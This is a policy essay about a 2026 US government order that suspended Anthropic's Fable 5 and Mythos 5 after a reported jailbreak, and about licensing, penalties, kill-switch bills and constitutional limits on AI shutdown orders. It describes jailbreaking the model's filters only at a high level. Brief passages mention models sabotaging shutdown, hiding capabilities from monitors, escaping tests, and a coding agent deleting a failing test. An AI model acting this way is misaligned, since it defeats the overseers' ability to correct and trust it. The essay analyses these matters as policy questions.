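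Monitoring can find misuse that a filter misses, because it covers many requests over days or weeks. A request to look for flaws in one login page is ordinary, but 40 such requests in a night, each about a different hospital, are unusual. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. It admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy has a real drawback with customers.

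When a company finds an attacker through monitoring, it can close the account. This achieves little without a proper identity check, because an attacker with another card and email address may be back within the hour.

Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that all these controls make private companies the gatekeepers of a dangerous technology. These companies earn money by giving people access.

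### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Fable 5 went to the general public, with strong filters as its main protection. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and its safety depended on the choice of customers. It went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had started in April so that selected organisations could use its best hacking model to secure software.

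Anthropic expected people to attack the filters. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. American and British officials, outside firms and the company's own teams then spent thousands of hours trying to get past the filters. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though Anthropic warned that somebody probably would one day. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

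### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next 24 hours as a scramble.

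The two sides disagree about how serious the finding was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Sacks is probably right about the refusal. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

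At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, but gave no technical details.

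Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that evening. An internet address gives only a rough location. A passport isn't enough either, because export law does not count a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States as a foreign person. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

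Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for Americans too and knew that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it for everyone. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. The official's statement fits a general shutdown better than a rule about foreigners, though it doesn't prove that Lutnick wanted to block Americans too.

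Nationality is a poor proxy for danger. The rule would have kept out a Canadian nurse but not an American ransomware gang. Companies may still have to prepare for another order like it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. The least intrusive method would be to check each user's status once, when the account opens, and keep only a yes or no. Business customers could certify their own staff. Companies would have to set up both methods before an order arrived.

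### Eighteen days of controls

On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. Four days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The representatives asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all to the same standard, and who would decide when Anthropic could restore access.

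Meanwhile Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 from the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

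The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This order is understandable because a way around Fable's filters matters a great deal when anyone can open an account, but hardly at all when the customer is a vetted power company that already has permission to do the work.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier to recognise the reported technique, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent user could still get through eventually, but the company says the resulting output isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI, tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The department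 lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down. But the company named the models it compared, so outsiders who have the Amazon report could check its results. Three less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic also tested whether eight models could produce the exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The government has published nothing that outsiders could check. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, then its parent department shut down a model over a weakness that CAISI's own testers considered slight.

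Anthropic's better point is that nobody has an agreed way of deciding how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it is drafting a scale with four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

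By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use such a scale but should score jailbreaks itself, because a developer will tend to rate jailbreaks of its own models as minor.

In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, tell officials promptly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside staff and computing power for government testing. It had already been doing some of this for nearly two years.

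### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has often used these letters to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's letter was the first to cut off every foreigner in the world.

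The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations let it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Either power applies to somebody typing questions into Fable 5 only if the model is a controlled item and using it remotely counts as exporting it.

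The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. A recipe for a missile coating is a clear example. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not specify which item Anthropic's models are required for. A Biden-era rule had put model weights, though not models as such, on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

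The second point is harder for the government to argue. The weights never left Anthropic's control, and the user received only text. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had treated remote use of software as something other than an export, provided that the user didn't receive the technology or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

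The government could answer that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the department explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the code.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory might eventually obtain much of the technology through distillation, by training its own model on enough of Fable's answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with the laborious process of recovering a program's human-readable source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't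 make a chatbot's answer a controlled release.

Rozenshtein, who called the legal basis at least plausible, separates three things the government might control. The weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only employees who have access to them. Particular answers might also qualify, such as instructions for operating a controlled cyber weapon. That theory would support a rule against supplying such answers to foreigners. It would support a ban on all access only if the filters didn't work, and the dispute was about whether they did.

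The order was also too broad, because the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to every country.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It argued that no statute gave the department this power, and it relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Rasser notes that this doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers describe in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on whether the department has this power, so the department can claim it again, and a short enough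 order may always end before a court can decide.

### Who chose the trusted partners

A list of trusted partners is in effect an exemption from a ban. In 2026, American developers and officials used several such lists.

Anthropic drew up the original list of partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. A business may generally choose its customers as it likes, but these choices had consequences abroad. Semafor reported that US officials were worried that one partner, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China. Intelligence agencies may well know more than Anthropic about such links, which is a good reason to let them object to a partner.

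On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a general release on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

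The permanent arrangement is supposed to come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the National Security Agency's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days and to work with it to choose trusted partners. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have it before the public does.

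| | Project Glasswing, before the June order | Mythos 5, from 26 June | GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Anthropic | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI, with the government informed of the names | Developer and government together |
| Who got in | A handful of partners at first | More than 100 US institutions | A small group | Not public |
| Stated purpose | Defensive security work | Operating and defending critical infrastructure | A short step before general release | Secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure |
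| Time limit | None | None, and the list could change at any time | None announced; it lasted 12 days | 30 days for the government, none for the partner stage |

At the end of July, officials finished the framework that fills in the details, and they have kept it secret. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued to see it and also asked for the documents that identify the trusted partners. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. One exemption claimed for the framework covers internal government documents, which is odd because large AI companies have already read it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports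 that officials largely left open-source developers out when they previewed the framework.

It is also unclear how much choice developers will keep. In July the government launched Gold Eagle, the software-flaw clearinghouse that the executive order had called for. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, quotes an unnamed source who expected future releases to need explicit government approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". That was untrue of Mythos 5 in late June, when Lutnick's annex determined who could have it. It may be true of a company that has received no letter, though any company that turns down a request now knows it could receive one.

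None of these arrangements gave a refused organisation anywhere to appeal. Anthropic could at least apply for a licence by following the instructions in Lutnick's first letter. A hospital missing from the annex could only ask Anthropic or the department to add it, without knowing what it had to prove. The executive order states that it creates no enforceable rights. The framework is secret, so those who might need to appeal can't find out whether it allows them to.

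### The case for speed and discretion

The government's defenders have a serious argument for acting quickly. Officials had a report from a credible company that anyone with a Fable account might be able to match the skills of the best hacking model, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable. The Commerce Department acted in about a day, whereas the EU took eleven months to ban nudification apps. If the report had been right, holding hearings first would have given attackers more time.

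The order was also reversible, and public access returned in under three weeks. Officials can undo a wrong decision about a hosted model in an afternoon, so they can reasonably act on weaker evidence than they would need to destroy a model or prosecute its developer.

Secrecy also has some advantages. If the government published a hacking threshold, foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry it most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Even the Center for American Progress, one of the order's harshest critics, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

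But this argument justifies a fast decision more than it justifies silence afterwards. Officials could have sent the letter on Friday evening and given Anthropic a written technical explanation by Monday. They could have published a summary once the new classifier was running and the bypass no longer worked. The government can also keep tests classified while making public the rule about who must take them. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that for decades export law stated publicly which encryption key lengths needed a licence, while the government's own methods stayed secret.

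### Licensing without rules

Critics from several camps think the administration has created a licensing system while denying it. The executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick's letter technically didn't contradict this, because the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order and the letter relied on export law. This distinction makes little practical difference to a company about to launch a model. Transformer, which favours government oversight of dangerous models, calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it came after release, without an agreed threshold or formal test.

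A system like this is easy to abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but no published rule forbids it, and with a secret list the public would not know.

Anthropic's history with the administration strengthens the suspicion. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Officials also restricted OpenAI's launch two weeks later, which a vendetta against Anthropic alone would not explain, but they made a request of OpenAI after threatening Anthropic with prosecution. If the government was treating the two companies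 alike, published criteria would have let it show this.

The shutdown also hurt people it was meant to protect. Security teams lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and allied governments learned that Washington could cut off tools they relied on just by sending a letter. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, argues that the order harmed defenders and helped Chinese competitors. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July, Sacks, who had defended the June order, responded that America would lose the AI race "if we bog ourselves down".

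The company that runs a hosted model is an excellent chokepoint, and Anthropic had both models offline within hours. The order cut off access but failed to separate permitted users from prohibited ones. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a common but weaker objection, that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a port or a factory. That fairly describes what happened with PGP and would be true of Kimi K3.

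Rasser proposes a graded response instead. A narrow jailbreak would call for a repair and closer monitoring, while a moderate increase in the risk of misuse would call for narrower access and fuller logs. Officials would restrict a model to approved users only if it had a high-risk ability and people could get round its safeguards. They would reserve full shutdowns for acute threats, using powers that Congress has yet to grant. The government would have to prove its case, and a restriction would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. Under this proposal, Fable 5 would have stayed online in June while engineers fixed the filter if Anthropic's account of the bypass is right, or been restricted to approved users if Sacks's account is right.

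Somebody has to check the claim quickly to choose between those accounts. Rasser wants an emergency review within 72 hours. That is too little time to evaluate a new model, but it may be enough to test one reported trick against existing results. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations and could do this work, but it has only about 30 staff.

De Mooy proposes that the government publish the list's criteria for access and give written reasons for restricting a model. A different authority would hear a developer's appeal, and a model would go on general release when the review period ended unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Customers should have these rights too. The executive order names rural hospitals and community banks among its intended beneficiaries, and they are the least able to negotiate a place on a private list. A hospital could qualify by proving its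 identity, naming the staff who will use the model, agreeing to have their use logged and limiting that use to its own systems. Independent testers also need a way onto the list.

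## Penalties, shutdown orders and legal limits

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours because ignoring it could have led to prosecution. Most AI laws carry much lighter penalties, usually a fine, and the fines in American state law are too small to matter much to the largest companies.

### Fines in force and proposed

California's Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company just above the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum for a first violation. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

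Under the EU AI Act, breaking one of the bans in Article 5, such as the one on nudification tools, can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. General-purpose model developers that neglect their duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, again whichever is higher. The European Commission can also tell such a developer to withdraw a model, and fine it for refusing.

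For small businesses, however, the Act uses the lower of the two figures. A nudification site with €1 million in turnover therefore risks at most €70,000, although sites like this are the main target of the ban. Orders to take these sites offline will matter more than fines.

Bills in Congress mostly set fines by the day. Senator Josh Hawley's bill sets a minimum of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A federal draft from June 2026 sets a maximum of $1 million a day, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day for ordinary breaches and $10 million for defying an emergency order, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch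 Act* (2026) has the highest daily fines, at up to $2 million for ordinary breaches and $20 million for defying a shutdown order.

### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the fine it expects to pay is larger than what it would gain by breaking the rule. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the fine and *G* the gain, the fine deters when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

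Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue could gain $10 million by breaking a safety rule for 30 days. In the table, one euro equals one dollar and the breach counts as a single violation.

| Rule | Largest fine | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | Even certain detection is not enough |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | €15 million | 67% |
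| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | 33% |
| EU bans in Article 5 | €35 million | 29% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | 17% |

The calculation leaves out several costs. One breach may involve several violations, and New York triples its maximum penalty after the first. Victims can sue, and after a serious accident the damages could be far larger than any fine. Customers may also leave, though this is less certain than companies' lawyers suggest. Facebook's shares rose in July 2019 on news that the US Federal Trade Commission would fine it $5 billion over privacy, about 9% of its previous year's revenue.

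Liability is also limited, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $10 billion took a small risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, others would bear most of the loss if the damage occurred. This is a good reason to stop some models in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, but better detection is usually worth more in practice because it also ends the danger sooner. Criminologists such as Daniel Nagin have found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than severe punishment does, although most of that evidence is about street crime. For AI, this favours spending on inspectors and whistleblower rewards before raising fines again.

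Defying a shutdown order would almost certainly be detected, because anyone can see whether a public service is still running. A penalty of $20 million a day (about $7.3 billion a year) should therefore deter a company that earns less than that from the model. But $20 million would be less than three hours' revenue for Anthropic. The AI Kill Switch Act also lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the order, which is more useful against a company of that size because executives who defy a judge can go to jail.

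### Prison and dissolution

Sanders and Casar would punish people who break their ban on superintelligence with up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

Shareholders pay a company's fines, while the manager who ordered the breach may keep a bonus. Prison sentences correct this weakness, but they require a clear offence. The July FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, and an executive who has received such an order knows what it requires. Someone training a model can't be nearly as sure whether it will "match or exceed" human performance.

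Dissolution is harder to justify because a court can't undo a mistake. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice in the Enron scandal. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then little of the firm remained. Closing an AI company would also leave its creditors with a claim on valuable model weights, so someone would have to secure or destroy the weights first. The Sanders-Casar agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but not of the company's other dangerous models. A penalty this severe also gives managers a reason to hide a forbidden model, unless the law treats prompt reporting more leniently.

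### The kill switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to maintain the technical means to cut off users and stop the systems.

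The Secretary of Homeland Security would consider requiring responses that match the severity and urgency of the risk. The mildest is throttling, in which the company slows the model's answers, limits who can use it or gives it less computing power. A company could also disable one capability, such as running code on other computers. Suspension and full shutdown are the strongest measures. Customers who depend on the model, such as hospitals, might move to a backup or an earlier version.

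In an emergency, the Secretary could order any proportionate action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and logs, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Officials would then check that it had, by inspection if necessary.

However, the Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown, hiding its capabilities from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. Discovering that a model can design a nerve agent is not a covered incident, so the bill could not enforce a ban on that capability before someone used it.

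In another respect, the trigger is too broad. "Loss of control" includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug arguably does this, but that wouldn't warrant involving Homeland Security. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing", without specifying whether the exclusion still applies after the agents have escaped the test. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack, which its sponsors cite as a reason to pass it.

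A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and must obey it in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is denied. A company that defied the order for that whole period could owe $140 million before getting an answer. A company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court held that penalties can't be so heavy that companies are afraid to challenge a law in court. The bill partly addresses this by making good faith a factor in setting fines.

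### Orders before harm

Other proposals would let the government act before any harm occurs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only after making a new finding. Each order must specify how the developer can get it lifted.

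Anthropic's own draft uses a similar trigger, according to a Tech Times UK article based on a Politico report. The trigger is a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Independent evaluators would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, and the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

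Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a third approach, based on a duty of care. Developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that a company is taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of that month.

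| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has happened | Homeland Security Secretary | No expiry date | Secretary, then a federal appeals court |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | 45 or 90 days | Administrative hearing, then federal courts |
| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | The government; details unsettled | Not published | Federal court |
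| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | The judge hears the case before any suspension |

Critics of Anthropic's draft object that it lets technology firms dictate an acceptable number of deaths. The objection is weak because the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures and any emergency threshold has to be set somewhere. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. A model that can help make a virus may pose no immediate threat, and its weights may already be public by the time the danger is imminent. A serious and well-evidenced risk should be enough to justify an order blocking publication.

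The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't have allowed the June order, because researchers had found a jailbreak but no covered incident had occurred. The FRONTIER Act might have allowed a provisional order on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Its 45-day limit would have made no difference, since the June controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic's draft would have required officials to persuade a judge first, which is a good rule even though it benefits the company. Getting a judge's approval needn't be slow, because federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, before hearing the other side.

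The newest bills cover more than emergencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also promise civil penalties and due process (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can manage would grow 32-fold in that time.

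### Prior restraint

A developer that receives an order can challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard or read it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that approval regulation would be easier to defend against such challenges than research classification. Under approval regulation, a developer needs permission to train a model, publish its weights or sell access to it. Under research classification, the government makes certain AI discoveries secret, as it does with nuclear weapons research.

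A court would first have to decide whether a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect protection for training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, and for text that people produce with a model's help. They expect none for the weights, which instruct a machine and which nobody reads. They compare weights with object code, citing the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without an arms-export licence. The comparison is sensible, but little legal authority supports it. Bernstein's case was about readable source code, and the appeals court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

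Research papers are much more clearly speech. To stop one, the government would have to show that publishing it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a test from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case. A judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. A paper on training models more cheaply would be harder to block, because somebody would still have to build the model and misuse it before any harm occurred.

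Courts treat a licensing scheme more leniently if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. If a rule has nothing to do with the content of speech, the safeguards are unnecessary and the rule needs only a substantial connection to an important government interest. But a rule that tests whether a model gives weapon instructions depends on content, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is a much stricter standard.

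Mark and Scher think the government could pass it, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflict, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The case supports their view less than they suggest, because the law covered help coordinated with particular groups, and a developer that publishes weights may have no contact with any terrorist.

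They are still right that an approval scheme is easier to defend, because a legislature can write the four safeguards into it, while no drafting can make a research paper immediately dangerous. But the advantage depends on the details. "Unacceptably dangerous" is not a clear standard, and an outright ban like the Sanders-Casar one is closer to the kind of restraint that courts presume is illegal.

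If courts treat a model's release as speech, the burden of proof may fall on the government to show that the model is dangerous, not on developers to show that it is safe. A law could still require developers to complete a fixed set of tests, then leave the government to show that the results justify blocking the release. This would keep most of the value of testing before release and be more likely to be upheld in court than a law requiring developers to prove safety.

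### Authority, vagueness and juries

Approval rules also need authority from Congress. Mark and Scher expect the major questions doctrine to prevent an agency from creating such a scheme under an old, general law. Discussing the June executive order, Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) similarly argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. The MONITOR Act would supply that basis. Congress has had more reason to spell out what it is delegating since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

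A new law has to be clear enough to enforce. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges couldn't tell which crimes it covered. A 20-year sentence that depends on whether an AI system matches human performance across "a broad range" of tasks would invite the same challenge. Congress could avoid it by naming a test and a score in the statute, or by having an agency publish them before anyone can face charges.

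Agencies may also need a jury trial to collect fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act has Homeland Security impose fines after its own hearing, and a company facing $20 million a day would surely demand a jury. The company might not get one, because breaching a new safety duty is less like common-law fraud than securities fraud is. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem for ordinary breaches, because attorneys general have to sue to collect the penalties.

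Mark and Scher see little risk from the constitutional right to due process, provided the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For example, a developer that has passed every required test might be entitled to release its model unless the government objects within 30 days. They worry more that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

### Preventing political misuse

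A government that can stop models can also influence which companies succeed. The Just Security essay argues that the Trump administration governs by controlling chokepoints that others have to pass through, and uses them to reward allies and punish enemies. Large developers may welcome this because official approval gives them prestige and keeps smaller rivals out. The essay warns that making the voluntary system compulsory could entrench this arrangement.

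That is a fair warning about the MONITOR Act, but a compulsory system can leave officials less discretion than a voluntary one with secret rules. Under the July FRONTIER Act, for example, the Commerce Secretary would have to give reasons in writing, send every order to Congress and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. An official with a grudge could still disrupt a company for 45 days, but would have to defend doing so in public or in court.

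The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker checks on these orders. The Secretary who issued an order also decides whether to reconsider it, and the two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. Congress gets a report, but the order has no expiry date, so it can outlast its justification. An expiry date and a quick hearing before a judge would fix most of these problems.

Anthropic's draft and the July FRONTIER Act would also stop other federal agencies from restricting models on the same grounds, which would make it harder to use another law to get around the safeguards. Officials could still get around them by giving a different reason. The June letter, for example, cited foreign military intelligence.

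The Constitution also gives developers some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing views the officials dislike. But a developer has to show that officials did this, which is difficult when the criteria are secret. Published test scores would help, because a company could show that officials had not acted against a rival with the same score.

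Most of these safeguards protect companies from unjustified orders, but a corrupt official could also ignore a friend's dangerous model, and the friend would never appeal. Publishing approvals as well as refusals would expose some of this favouritism, and so would letting states enforce the rules. The July FRONTIER Act allows state attorneys general to sue over ordinary breaches. They have political motives too, but they don't all belong to the president's party. The July version would have overridden some state safety laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, its revision and the other two leading bills would leave stronger state laws in place.
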